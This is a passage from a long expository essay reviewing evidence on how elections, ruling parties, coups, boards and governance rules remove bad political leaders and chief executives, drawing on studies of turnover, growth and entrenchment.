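Leaders of established democracies made up 27 percent of the sample but 36 percent of the leaders who stood out (16 of 44). Leader quality varies somewhat more in autocracies, but Easterly and Pennings found that luck varies almost twice as much there, which makes good and bad autocrats harder to pick out. The higher share therefore doesn't mean that democratic leaders matter more. It does point to a serious problem for people who hope to find a good autocrat and keep him. Even with the whole record, economists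 can't tell most good autocrats from lucky ones, and people living under an autocrat have less to go on.

### One-man rule and party rule

Lee governed Singapore through a disciplined party with a cabinet and courts, while Mobutu replaced officials and jailed people at will in Zaire. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares growth in institutionalized autocracies, such as Singapore, with growth in personalist regimes, such as Zaire. From 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. At these rates, income roughly triples in fifty years in the first two groups and doubles in the third.

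Averages like these could mislead, since personal rule may simply be more common in countries that would have grown slowly anyway. Blattman and colleagues therefore estimated the equation

income = a × A + p × P + effect of income in the last four years + country effect + year effect + error

in which income is the logarithm of income per person, A is 1 for any autocracy and 0 for a democracy, and P is 1 only if the autocracy is also personalist. So a is the gap between institutionalized autocracies and democracies, and p is the extra gap for personal rule. The country effect means that the equation compares each country with itself under different regimes. The year effect removes worldwide booms and slumps. Past income matters because regimes often fall during a recession, and without it the equation would blame the new regime for a slump that began under the old one.

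Before dividing autocracies into two kinds, they checked whether autocracies as a group fell behind economically, using eight lists of which countries were autocracies. With five of the lists, a move from democracy to autocracy reduced income by 0.5 to 0.8 percent in the first year. With the other three, they found no significant effect. The lists differ in which countries they cover and how they define democracy. Some are based only on whether voters choose the government in contested elections, while others combine experts' ratings of many features. Two of the three lists that showed no significant effect leave out small countries and have gaps for some large ones.

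Personal rule is harder to measure than autocracy, so the researchers tried six indicators of it. The table gives the extra first-year change in income for personalist regimes compared with institutionalized ones.

| What the indicator is based on | Change in income | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's hold on offices and freedom from party and army | −1.0% | Yes |
| Experts' classification of the regime as personalist | −0.6% | No |
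| The ruler's control of party, army and security forces | +0.1% | No |
| Formal limits on the chief executive | +0.1% | No |
| Concentration of power in the presidency | +0.2% | No |
| Number of bodies able to veto policy | −0.9% | Yes |

Only two of the six show a clear penalty. Blattman and colleagues emphasise that, in all six, personalist regimes do significantly worse than institutionalized autocracies wherever they do significantly worse than democracies, and that institutionalized autocracies never fall significantly behind democracies. Anyone who believes that autocracy slows growth should therefore attribute the slowdown to personal rule, though a reader can doubt both claims.

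The indicators also differ on which regimes count as personalist. Most correlations between them are around 0.2, where 1 means full agreement. Their ratings broadly match in classing Pinochet's Chile as personalist, but not for Mao's China. The penalty might be real and some of the indicators poor, or the two that show it might be measuring something other than personal rule.

Blattman and colleagues used the same method on other outcomes to see how personal rule might do damage. With the first indicator, private investment and productivity were lower under personalist rulers, while public investment wasn't, and riots were about 9 percentage points more likely in a given year. This fits the idea that investors fear a ruler who can take their property and whom no party or legislature can stop. With the veto indicator, the differences were in school enrolment, child mortality, tax revenue and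 civil war, which fits the selectorate theory's claim that rulers with few supporters neglect public goods. Inflation, trade and market reforms differed little either way. Advisers who hide bad news and ministers picked for loyalty are other possible causes, but these tests don't measure them.

A causal reading depends on sequential exogeneity, the assumption that, after controlling for country, year and past income, unexpected changes in income are unrelated to the country's present or past type of regime. This would fail if, for example, a president learned that the main oil field was running dry and closed parliament before the money ran out. Income would then drop after the move to personal rule, but the cause would be the oil. Controlling for four years of past income wouldn't solve this, because only the president saw the slump coming. Blattman and colleagues say that causal claims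 need caution, and the results are best read as strong descriptions of what tends to follow a change of regime.

### What the growth figures miss

Unchecked rulers also control the statistics office, so they can exaggerate growth. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of each country's lights at night, which governments cannot easily fake. He found that the same increase in light came with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their annual growth by as much as 35 percent.

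If both kinds of autocracy exaggerated by that much, true growth would be about 1.7 percent a year in institutionalized autocracies and 1.0 percent in personalist ones. The gap between them would remain, but institutionalized autocracies would no longer match democracies. Blattman and colleagues ran a check based on Martínez's method and found no consistent sign that personalist regimes under-report their income, which would have made their growth look worse than it was. This supports the comparison between the two kinds of autocracy more than the comparison with democracies.

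Even accurate growth figures would be an incomplete measure of good rule. They leave out political prisoners, and a famine may show up only as a few bad years. Eisenhower ranks among the worst leaders in Easterly and Pennings's estimates, partly because Western Europe was growing quickly at the time, but few historians would rank his presidency that low. Rizio and Skali also examined employment and public spending on health and education. They again found more autocrats with unusually poor results than chance would produce, but no such excess of autocrats with unusually good results.

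Because growth is weak evidence of a ruler's motives, Rizio and Skali treat their count of growth-positive autocrats as an upper limit on the number of benevolent ones. The limit holds only if benevolence means pursuing growth. A well-intentioned ruler might choose cleaner air over faster growth and so be missing from the count.

The evidence that institutionalized autocracies do as well as democracies also has a statistical weakness. With the most favourable data, the estimated difference is close to zero, but its margin of error is about 0.7 percent of income in the first year. The average penalty for all autocracies on the same list of countries is 0.6 percent, so the study can't rule out a penalty that large for institutionalized autocracies.

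Even if some autocracies do match democracies on growth, this weakens the case for giving a gifted leader a free hand, because the autocracies that keep up are the ones that constrain their rulers. The regimes where nobody can obstruct the ruler have the worst records. Singapore under Lee is better evidence for a capable ruling party than for an unchecked ruler.

The checks also do not always last. Blattman and colleagues note that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping have both dismantled limits on their own power in recent years. A country that accepts party rule because of its growth record may later come under the personal rule of someone who rose through the party.

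## How fast elections, parties and coups remove bad rulers

People who cannot identify a good ruler in advance may still be able to remove a bad one, and Popper wanted institutions to make this possible. Researchers have recorded when and how several thousand national leaders left office, so they can estimate how quickly such removals happen. The important measure is how much faster bad rulers leave than good ones.

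### How long rulers last and how they leave

The Archigos dataset lists the people who actually held power in 188 countries between 1875 and 2004, whatever their official titles. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) found that half of all leaders were out of office within two years. The average was higher, at just over four years, because one leader in twenty lasted more than sixteen.

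Of the exits whose cause is known, 69 percent were regular, which covers lost elections, party decisions, term limits and voluntary retirement. Another 20 percent were irregular, meaning people inside the country broke the rules to remove the leader, usually by force. Death and illness account for 9 percent, and removal by other states for the remaining 2 or 3 percent. After 1918, soldiers carried out almost two thirds of the irregular removals, and popular protest brought down only 31 leaders.

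Some kinds of government replace leaders much faster than others. In the table below, the times in office for democracies and autocracies come from Bueno de Mesquita's Hoover Institution essay, which covers two centuries. Their yearly rates, for 1963 to 2001, come from Burke's *Economic Growth and Political Survival* (2011). The rates for military regimes and monarchies come from Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, which classifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. All the rates exclude natural deaths and foreign invasions, but Burke's include leaders who retired or reached a term limit.

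| Kind of government | Leaders who leave per year | Time in office |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | about 30% | median 1.7 years, mean 3.0 |
| Autocracies | about 10% | median 3.2 years, mean 6.7 |
| Military regimes | 16 to 20% | about 5 to 6 years if the rate is constant |
| Monarchies | about 5% | about 20 years if the rate is constant |

Ruling parties remove their leaders only slightly more often than royal families do. Military rulers lose power much faster, probably because their colleagues also command troops. But according to Geddes and her colleagues, fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies led to democracy, and in about half the same group stayed in power under a new leader.

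Rulers who survive their first years become much harder to remove. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers autocrats other than monarchs who were in power between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31 percent died in office, 24 percent fell to a revolt and only 10 percent to a coup. Those who had also reached the age of 65 ruled for a median of thirty years. Regimes usually survive a dictator's death in office. Of the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, 87 percent left a regime that remained intact through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a press release on an earlier study by Frantz and Kendall-Taylor.

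The removal rate may fall because rivals removed the bad rulers early, leaving mostly good ones, as in the model of Kartik and colleagues, or because the surviving rulers got rid of everyone able to replace them. The political scientist Milan Svolik favours the second explanation, and Mobutu's 32 years in power are hard to reconcile with the first.

The risk of punishment after losing power gives some leaders a strong reason to hold on. In Archigos, 93 percent of leaders who left by the rules suffered no punishment in the following year. Of those whom domestic opponents removed irregularly, only 19 percent escaped punishment, while 43 percent went into exile, 18 percent went to prison and 20 percent died violently. Geddes and her colleagues found that 69 percent of personalist rulers faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 percent of leaders of ruling parties. So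 even a personalist ruler who thinks a successor would govern better has a personal reason to stay.

### How much poor performance shortens a ruler's stay

To test whether bad rulers leave sooner, researchers usually measure rulers' performance by economic growth. But a slump just before a leader's fall doesn't prove that the slump caused the fall, because investors may already have seen a coup coming. Burke therefore used changes in growth that came from export prices, trading partners' economies, rainfall and temperature, which are mostly outside a government's control. Ottinger and Voigtländer used the same method with royal inbreeding.

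Burke found that one percentage point less growth raised the chance of a change of leader in the next year by 1.1 percentage points, from an average of 16 percent. A simple comparison that did not use outside shocks to growth gave only 0.3 points. The effect was about as large in autocracies as in democracies, though the estimate for democracies alone is imprecise. Burke again found little difference between the two in a later published version, which covered 162 countries up to 2006.

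For a rough estimate of how well this would separate good leaders from bad ones, suppose half of all leaders add 1.5 points to yearly growth and the other half subtract 1.5, which is close to the typical spread that Jones and Olken estimated. Burke's larger figure then implies that about 32 percent of bad leaders and 28 percent of good ones would leave each year in democracies, compared with 12 and 8 percent in autocracies. Bad leaders would hold power 47 percent of the time in democracies and 42 percent in autocracies, compared with 50 percent in both if growth had no effect on who was removed.

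So weak growth does little to speed up the exit of moderately bad leaders in either system. Democracies do slightly worse in this calculation because so many of their leaders leave for other reasons. Large slumps have more effect. Burke estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in growth raises the chance of a leader's exit by 8 percentage points, half the average rate.

The calculation probably understates how well people judge their rulers. Burke's shocks come from luck, and he expected people to blame leaders more for damage they caused themselves. Voters also care about wars, scandals and public services. But if leaders lose office over the price of copper, some of the turnover in every system is due to luck.

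Nunn, Qian and Wen (2018), in *Distrust and Political Turnover*, found that severe downturns are more likely to bring down governments in countries where people trust each other less. They found this only in democracies, and only for leaders who left office by the rules, which suggests that it works through elections.

Slow growth makes an autocrat more likely to fall, but also more likely to attack the people who might take over. Burke found that one extra percentage point of growth reduced the number of purges, in which rulers jail or execute opponents, by about 35 percent in the same year.

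Autocracies may also remove the wrong people. Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, argues that autocrats willing to reform tend either to introduce democracy or to lose power quickly, so those who remain are mostly skilful opponents of reform. He found that 58 percent of autocrats had a college degree in their first year in office, but only 36 percent of those in their thirtieth year did. Yu and Jong-A-Pin (2016) add that when a revolt threatens, a small ruling group prefers a leader with military experience to one who is good at running the economy. Neither paper measures intentions directly, but both suggest that long survival in an autocracy is a poor sign of good intentions.

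### Voters who learn about corruption

Elections should work better when voters know what their leaders have done. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began to choose municipalities by lottery and audit how they had spent federal money. It published the results and sent them to the media. Some towns received their audit before the October 2004 mayoral elections and others afterwards. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2007) compared mayors from the two groups who had the same level of recorded corruption.

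The audits reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by about 20 percent, and by more in towns with a local radio station. In the version that Ferraz and Finan published in 2008, two recorded violations lowered a mayor's chance by about 7 percentage points, from roughly 41 to 34 percent. So voters punished corruption, but about a third of these mayors still won a second term after auditors had documented it.

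The study led donors and charities to hope that informing voters would be enough to make politicians more accountable. A project called Metaketa then tested this. Its researchers planned seven randomised trials in six countries and agreed before seeing any results how they would combine them, so that nobody could later pick out the trials that had worked. Six went ahead, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. In each, researchers gave some voters information about their politicians' records shortly before an election, for example in leaflets, text messages or videos. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues pooled the results in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019) and found that the average effect on votes was close to zero, whether the news was better or worse than voters had expected.

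The contrast is sharpest in Brazil, where both studies took place. In the Metaketa trial there, Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo told voters in Pernambuco state whether auditors had approved their mayor's accounts. Voters said in a survey that they would punish a mayor whose accounts had been rejected, but the information made no real difference to how they voted.

One likely reason for the difference is that the federal audits were public. Radio presenters discussed them, rival candidates could use them for months, and each voter knew that others had heard the same news. Leaflets that arrived a few weeks before the vote had none of these advantages. Voters may also have ignored the leaflets because they already thought poorly of their politicians, or taken the audits more seriously because federal inspectors had found the corruption themselves. No experiment has separated these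 explanations, but together the studies suggest that voters act on bad news when the press and the opposition have time to spread it.

Elections also remove bad rulers slowly by design, since even perfectly informed voters must wait for the next one. A Brazilian mayor who steals in the first year of a four-year term can stay until it ends unless a court or the town council steps in.

In a 2008 paper, the economist David Lee measured the incumbency advantage by comparing parties that had barely won a US House seat with parties that had barely lost one. Since luck decides very close races, the two groups should otherwise be alike. In the next election, the narrow winners received about 8 percentage points more of the vote than the narrow losers, enough to protect many mediocre members from better challengers.

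The advantage isn't universal. Marko Klašnja and Rocío Titiunik's *The Incumbency Curse* (2017) applied the same method to Brazilian mayors and found that winning office hurt a party's chances at the next election. It blamed term limits, which leave voters with Barro's last-term problem, and parties too weak to solve it. Voters then punish the party for the mayor's record, so parties can lose office more often without mayors having any more reason to behave well.

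In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Ferraz and Finan used the same audits to measure the last-term problem. They found that mayors who could run again stole about 27 percent less than mayors who could not, which is evidence that sanctioning works.

Elections also improve selection, according to a study of American governors by James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011). Some states limited governors to one term and others to two, which let the researchers separate the effect of selection from the effect of facing re-election. Among first-term governors, those who could run again had faster growth and lower taxes than those who could not, because they faced the threat of defeat. Among governors who could not run again, those whom voters had already re-elected did better than those limited to a single term, because voters had kept the more able governors, though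 second-term governors had also had more practice.

### Presidents who outstay their terms

Term limits remove bad presidents on a fixed date, unless the presidents evade them. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by the political scientist Kristin McKie on leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to get around the limit and about half of those failed, so roughly one in six stayed on.

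Presidents who evade term limits usually do so by means that are legal in form. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), the legal scholar Mila Versteeg and her colleagues studied presidents since 2000 and found that most evaders amended the constitution. Others adopted a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, or persuaded judges to reinterpret the limit. Some put a loyal stand-in into office, as Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev from 2008 to 2012, or postponed the election. Putin later used constitutional amendments too, which in 2020 reset the count of his terms and allow him to stay until 2036.

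Leaders who succeed in extending their term limits usually stay in power for a long time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz list thirteen authoritarian leaders who did so between 1992 and 2009. Twelve of them stayed for at least another decade or died in office. The exception was Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, whom protesters drove out after seven years. These leaders were strong enough to win the fight over the limit, so the extension itself may not have kept them in power. The doctoral thesis *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites a broader count, in which 86 of 106 attempts to overstay by unconstitutional means between 1945 and 2020 succeeded. That success rate is higher than McKie's, probably because the two counts use different definitions of an attempt.

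Populists usually come to power through elections. *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) identifies 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020, counting leaders as populist if their politics centred on a struggle between the people and a corrupt elite. It compares each country with a weighted mix of other countries whose economies had moved in the same way before the populist arrived. After fifteen years, income per person was about 10 percent lower than in the comparison, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of growth lost every year.

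This method accounts for slumps that had already begun, but not for trouble that voters foresaw and economists' figures did not yet show. Even so, a loss of this size under freely elected leaders is evidence against the idea that elections select good leaders.

Voters also keep populists in office longer. Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk, in *The Populist Harm to Democracy* (2018), found that populists who took office in democracies stayed about twice as long as other elected leaders and were almost five times as likely to last more than ten years. Only 34 percent of them left after a free and fair election or because they respected a term limit. The costs that Funke and colleagues found build up slowly, and a leader who has taken over the courts and broadcasters in the meantime may no longer need to fear losing office because of them.

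Rigging elections removes much of their effect on how rulers govern. Collier and Hoeffler studied elections around the world and found that illicit tactics such as fraud are widespread and weaken a government's incentive to manage the economy well. A country can therefore keep holding elections while the rate at which it removes bad leaders falls towards that of an autocracy.

This is becoming more common. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which rates countries with the help of thousands of experts, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024 in its *Democracy Report 2025*, the first autocratic majority in about twenty years. Democracy was declining in 45 countries. Of these, 27 had been democracies when the decline began, and only nine still were. Critics have argued that recent pessimism colours the experts' judgements, but the record also includes objective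 events such as cancelled elections and jailed candidates. By Popper's test, people in the other eighteen countries appear to have lost much of their protection against bad governments within a few years, mostly under leaders they had elected.

### Promotion contests in China

Rivals can also compete inside a ruling party. The Chinese Communist Party appoints the leaders of every province, and for decades it told them to make growth a priority. In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou studied provincial party secretaries and governors from 1979 to 1995. Those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. A one-standard-deviation improvement in growth raised the chance of promotion by about a third. Many economists took this as an explanation of China's boom, in which officials competed for promotion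 without elections, much as firms compete for customers.

Later studies have weakened this account. In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu followed the careers of Central Committee members and found no sign that strong growth earned a higher rank. Ties to senior leaders, education and success in collecting revenue did help. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015) found that growth improved a provincial leader's chances mainly if the leader already had connections at the top. Michael Wiebe reran several well-known studies of city leaders and found that their results depended on particular choices of data and method.

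The evidence for the promotion contest is better at lower levels of government. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan (2018) found that economic performance mattered for promotion in counties but not in provinces. This makes sense if the party's leaders see county officials as managers and provincial leaders as potential rivals. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler is wary of able ministers for the same reason. The contest rewards officials for reporting growth as well as for producing it. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that officials in the province had falsified its fiscal figures for several years.

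No contest of this kind applies to China's top leader. After Mao, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues tried to make up for this with rules, and the 1982 constitution limited the president to two five-year terms. In March 2018 the National People's Congress removed the limit by 2,958 votes to two. Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022 and as president in 2023. The presidency is the least powerful of his three main posts, and the other two, party leader and chairman of the military commission, never had a formal term limit. The vote therefore mattered mostly because it ended the expectation that a Chinese leader would hand over power after ten years.

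A party can therefore be quite good at removing poor county officials but have no reliable way to remove a poor leader. Removing the leader requires other senior members to be willing to act together against someone who controls their careers.

### Does turnover cause growth?

If competition removes bad leaders, countries that change leaders more often might grow faster. Bueno de Mesquita found that since 1961, growth rose with the number of leaders a country had had and then levelled off. This held in both democracies and autocracies, though the gain was smaller in autocracies. He concluded that Washington was wrong to value stable leadership in poor countries, because apparent stability often means that nobody can remove the ruler.

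Cause could run either way, though. Burke found that slow growth within a country brings leaders down, so years of turnover tend to be years of poor growth, which would make turnover look harmful. Bueno de Mesquita found the opposite because he compared whole countries over about forty years. Slumps that topple leaders cannot explain his pattern, but growth that changes the political system could. Treisman found that higher income makes a move towards democracy more likely over ten to twenty years, usually after a dictator has left. A country that grows fast for two decades may therefore start holding regular elections and so have more leaders.

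Growth and turnover of leaders may also share a cause. Independent courts, for instance, protect investors and make it harder for a president to jail a challenger. A country with such courts would grow faster and change leaders more often even if neither caused the other.

He left out leaders who lasted less than a year, which excludes the most chaotic turnover, such as a series of coups a few months apart. Other economists have linked that kind of turnover to slow growth. His result is therefore about orderly competition more than about frequent change.

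Bueno de Mesquita also claimed that leaders who bring poverty keep their jobs longer than leaders who bring prosperity. This is true of all leaders taken together, because autocrats stay longer and their countries grew more slowly in his data. But it doesn't show that either autocracies or democracies reward failure. Within each, according to Burke, leaders who preside over faster growth are more likely to stay.

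## How fast boards and markets remove bad chief executives

A board should be able to remove a bad leader more easily than voters can. It has about ten members, can dismiss the chief executive at any time, and can watch the share price by the minute. If competition can separate good leaders from bad ones anywhere, it should do so in large companies.

### Why boards rarely fire anyone

Boards of large American companies openly fire about 2 percent of their chief executives a year. Either most of the others deserve to stay, or boards are protecting some who don't. To find out which, Taylor (2010) modeled the board's decision in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* and worked out what would make boards fire so few.

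In the model, a board hires a chief executive of unknown ability and learns from the results. Each year's profit, compared with the rest of the industry, reflects ability plus luck, so the board discounts a short record more than a long one, as Easterly and Pennings did with rulers' growth records. For example, if profits average 4 points below the industry's, the board might estimate the executive's ability at 0.8 points below average after one year, but 2 points below after four.

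The board then weighs the gain from an average successor against the cost of the change. Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and the board thinks its chief executive earns 2 percentage points less on them each year than an average one would, a loss of $200 million a year. If replacing the chief executive costs $300 million, the change pays for itself in a year and a half. If the directors behave as though it costs $1.3 billion, they will make the change only if the chief executive would otherwise stay more than six and a half years.

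Taylor gave these two costs in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the business school where he taught. The $300 million covers severance pay, recruiters and disruption. The other $1 billion represents how much more reluctant boards must be for the model to match the low number of firings. Taylor called this reluctance entrenchment and suggested that directors dislike the stress of a dismissal or the loss of a friend and ally. In his summary of the article, he gave a lower total of at least $200 million, but also attributed most of it to entrenchment.

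Without entrenchment, boards in Taylor's model would fire 13 percent of chief executives a year, but company values would rise by only about 3 percent. The gain is small because bad chief executives do some damage before anyone recognises them, replacing them costs money, and boards already dismiss the worst. Taylor found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, possibly because their directors care more about their public reputations.

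Some protection from dismissal may also do more good than harm. Dismissed chief executives who go on to run another company end up at one 90 percent smaller, so able people might refuse a job they could easily lose.

### Departures that only look voluntary

Taylor's estimate depends on the number of firings, which are hard to count because companies rarely admit to them. Researchers usually classify departures using press reports, the length of notice and the chief executive's age, and they treat nearly every departure after 60 as a retirement. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) avoids this classification by estimating how many chief executives left who would have stayed if their companies had done well.

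Their data cover American companies from 1993 to 2011. Where share returns had been in the top tenth, after adjusting for the industry, about 8 percent of chief executives left each year, presumably for reasons such as age or health. In the bottom tenth, about 18 percent left. The chance that poor results cause a departure is then

(all departures − ordinary departures) / (1 − ordinary departures) = (0.187 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077) ≈ 12 percent.

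The division allows for chief executives who would have left anyway. This method is cautious because it assumes that results cause no departures in the top tenth. Jenter and Lewellen also used a less cautious method, which estimates how many departures results cause even among strong performers.

| Kind of departure | Average per year | Per year among the worst performers |
|---|---|---|
| Forced, judging by press reports, notice and age | 2.8% | about 7% |
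| Caused by poor results, cautious method | 4.4% | about 12% |
| Caused by poor results, less cautious method | 6.4% | about 13% |
| All departures | 11.7% | about 18% |

Poor results explain between 38 and 55 percent of departures, about twice the share that researchers usually class as forced. Some of these chief executives may have quit without any push from the board, but their departure matters to the company either way.

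The new measure also makes long-serving chief executives look less secure. By the usual count, the chance of a forced exit falls from 4.6 percent in the second year to 1.0 percent from the seventeenth year on. By the new measure, the chance of leaving because of poor results falls only from 7.0 to 5.3 percent. Researchers seldom classify founders' exits as forced, but Jenter and Lewellen found no sign that founders were less likely than others to leave after poor results.

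Real boards gave results from three years earlier about a third of the weight they gave results from one year earlier, and mostly ignored anything older. In Taylor's model, by contrast, ability never changes, so a result from ten years ago should count as much as last year's. One explanation for the difference is that a person's fit with a company changes quickly as the business or the person changes. If so, even an excellent choice of leader goes out of date, and choosing well once is not enough. Or boards may punish recent failure to keep chief executives working hard, which would be sanctioning rather than selection.

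Boards also fire chief executives for bad luck, such as an industry downturn they didn't cause. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 3,365 departures and found that chief executives were about twice as likely to be forced out when their whole industry was doing badly as when it was doing well. Fisman and colleagues (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, suggested that shareholder pressure causes some of these mistakes, and that boards better protected from shareholders may make better decisions about whom to fire.

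A rough calculation allows a comparison with politics. Jenter and Lewellen's figures imply that a chief executive's chance of leaving in a given year rises by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation fall in results. Suppose half of all chief executives are bad, and their results are typically one standard deviation worse than good ones'. About 13 percent of the bad ones and 10 percent of the good ones would then leave each year, so bad ones would hold the job about 43 percent of the time. The similar calculation for national leaders gave 47 percent in democracies and 42 percent in autocracies. These figures depend on guesses about how much leaders differ, but they give no reason to think that boards are far better than voters at removing bad leaders.

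### Turnover in 2025 and 2026

The recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* called 2025 another record year for departures of chief executives. Departures then fell to 101 in the first half of 2026 among companies in the world's main share indices, the fewest for a first half in nine years of records, according to O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index*. In the S&P 500 the number fell from 36 to 30. Those who left had served 9.0 years on average, up from 6.6 a year earlier. Rising share prices had probably reduced the pressure on boards, and only 3 percent of campaigns by activist investors demanded a change of management.

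Turnover can be high without boards removing the right people. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) reports that in 2025 chief executives left 14 percent of companies in the bottom quarter of the S&P 500 by shareholder returns and 12 percent of the rest. In 2024 the rates were 18 and 7 percent, according to OAIMA's *Why CEO Turnover Is Rising in 2025* (2025), a summary of the same research. The ratio between the two rates, which determines how much time companies spend under bad leaders, fell from about 2.6 to 1.2 even as total turnover rose. The drop may be partly chance, since the bottom quarter contains only about 125 companies. The Conference Board also found that many of the 2025 changes came from long-term succession planning, not from a crisis.

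Boards may also be getting stricter about conduct. Exits over misconduct have doubled since 2024 (Ewen, 2026, *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024*). Conduct matters because growth and share prices, the usual measures, are weak evidence of a leader's motives.

Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chipmaker Nvidia and had run it since 1993, lost the job in November 2026. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Peck, 2026) described this as an ouster, while *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he had resigned, so his departure is hard to classify. His exit set off a fall across the stock market. On 18 November the board's new chair ruled out his return, according to *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* (Martin, 2026). Five days later, after President Trump had urged the board to bring him back, the directors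 voted unanimously to do so. Nvidia's shares rose by nearly 30 percent before the market opened.

The board cited Huang's "candor and ability" and said that input from senior officials had made it confident he was no risk to national security. Huang had no extra votes to protect him, and the board had the legal power to replace him, but investors and the president thought he was too valuable to lose. The jump in the share price may overstate his value, since investors were also relieved that a crisis had ended.

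A company can depend less on one person by preparing a successor. Celentano and Mello (2024) found that succession plans reduce the losses when a chief executive leaves and help boards judge the successor accurately from the start, especially when the successor comes from inside the company. They found no sign that the plans harm performance. Naming an heir is also less dangerous for a chief executive than for a monarch, because the law protects a dismissed chief executive's life and savings.

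### Rules that protect the people in charge

Companies can also adopt rules that make their managers harder to remove. *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2009) builds an index of six such rules. A staggered board puts only some of the directors, usually a third, up for election each year, so an outsider normally has to win two annual votes to gain a majority. A poison pill lets other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a hostile bidder's stake passes a set level, which makes the takeover far more expensive. A golden parachute promises managers a large payment if they lose their jobs after a takeover. The other three are limits on shareholders' power to change the bylaws, and requirements for more than a simple majority to approve mergers and to amend the company's charter.

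Companies with more of these rules had lower market values relative to their assets. Between 1990 and 2003, an investor who bought shares in companies with none of the rules and bet against companies with five or six would have earned an extra return of about 7 percent a year.

Managers of weak companies have more reason to protect themselves, so poor performance might lead to the rules and not the other way round. Bebchuk and colleagues found that companies with many of the rules in 1990 had lower values at the end of the period, even after allowing for their value in 1990, but cautioned that this didn't settle the cause.

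Later work weakened the result for returns. *Learning and the Disappearing Association Between Governance and Returns* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, 2010) found that the extra returns vanished between 2000 and 2008, probably because investors had learned to take the rules into account when they priced shares. *Cleaning Corporate Governance* (Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2021) checked the 24-rule index from which Bebchuk and colleagues drew their six rules and found an error rate of more than 80 percent. Correcting the errors substantially weakened the link between that wider index and returns.

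In *What Matters in Governance?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Martijn Cremers, Saura Masconale and Simone Sepe re-examined the six rules with data from 1978 to 2008. They found that rules directors can adopt alone, such as poison pills, were associated with lower company values, and rules that need shareholders' approval, such as staggered boards, with higher ones. They argue that shareholders can't tell a slow but promising project from a failing one and may sack a good board too soon. By agreeing to a staggered board, shareholders commit to waiting, though they can still replace the directors over two years. The finding is a correlation, and shareholders may agree to such rules mainly at companies they already trust. If it is causal, the effect of protecting a leader depends on who grants the protection.

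### What founder control buys and what it costs

Founders often get much stronger protection through dual-class shares, which give their shares more votes than other people's. Founders of some AI companies hold power this way. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) compared American companies with such shares to similar companies without them, from 1980 to 2019.

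At the end of the year they went public, dual-class companies had market values 14 percent higher relative to their assets than the comparison companies. The advantage shrank, and after seven to nine years the dual-class companies were on average worth less. Much of the early advantage came from companies whose founders were young and still in a senior post. Investors seem to pay extra for a founder who can carry out an unusual plan without interference.

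The later discount probably has several causes. A large, mature company needs different skills from a new one, and the founder may no longer be the best person to run it. Founders also tend to sell shares but keep most of their votes. Suppose a founder owns 20 of a company's 100 shares. Ten of hers carry ten votes each, and every other share carries one, so she has 58 percent of the votes. If she sells her ten one-vote shares, she owns 10 percent of the shares but still has 53 percent of the votes.

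But her incentives have changed. A $20 million company jet that is worth $3 million to her personally used to cost her $4 million as a shareholder and now costs her only $2 million. Cremers and colleagues found that companies where this gap between votes and ownership widened lost value relatively sharply.

Only about 20 percent of dual-class companies gave all their shares equal votes within ten years of going public. Cremers and colleagues favour a rule that would let the other shareholders vote after seven years on whether to keep the founder's extra votes.

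The evidence has limits. Investors may let founders keep control when a company is in great demand, and the high price may then fade for reasons unrelated to votes. Market value also measures what investors expect to earn, so a well-intentioned founder who gave up profits to make products safer than customers demanded might look like a bad leader in these figures.

### Heirs and star salespeople

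Replacing a leader helps only if the company chooses the successor well. Families that control a company often choose one of their own children. It's hard to tell whether this harms the company, because a family might give a child the job only when business is easy, or only when nobody else wants it.

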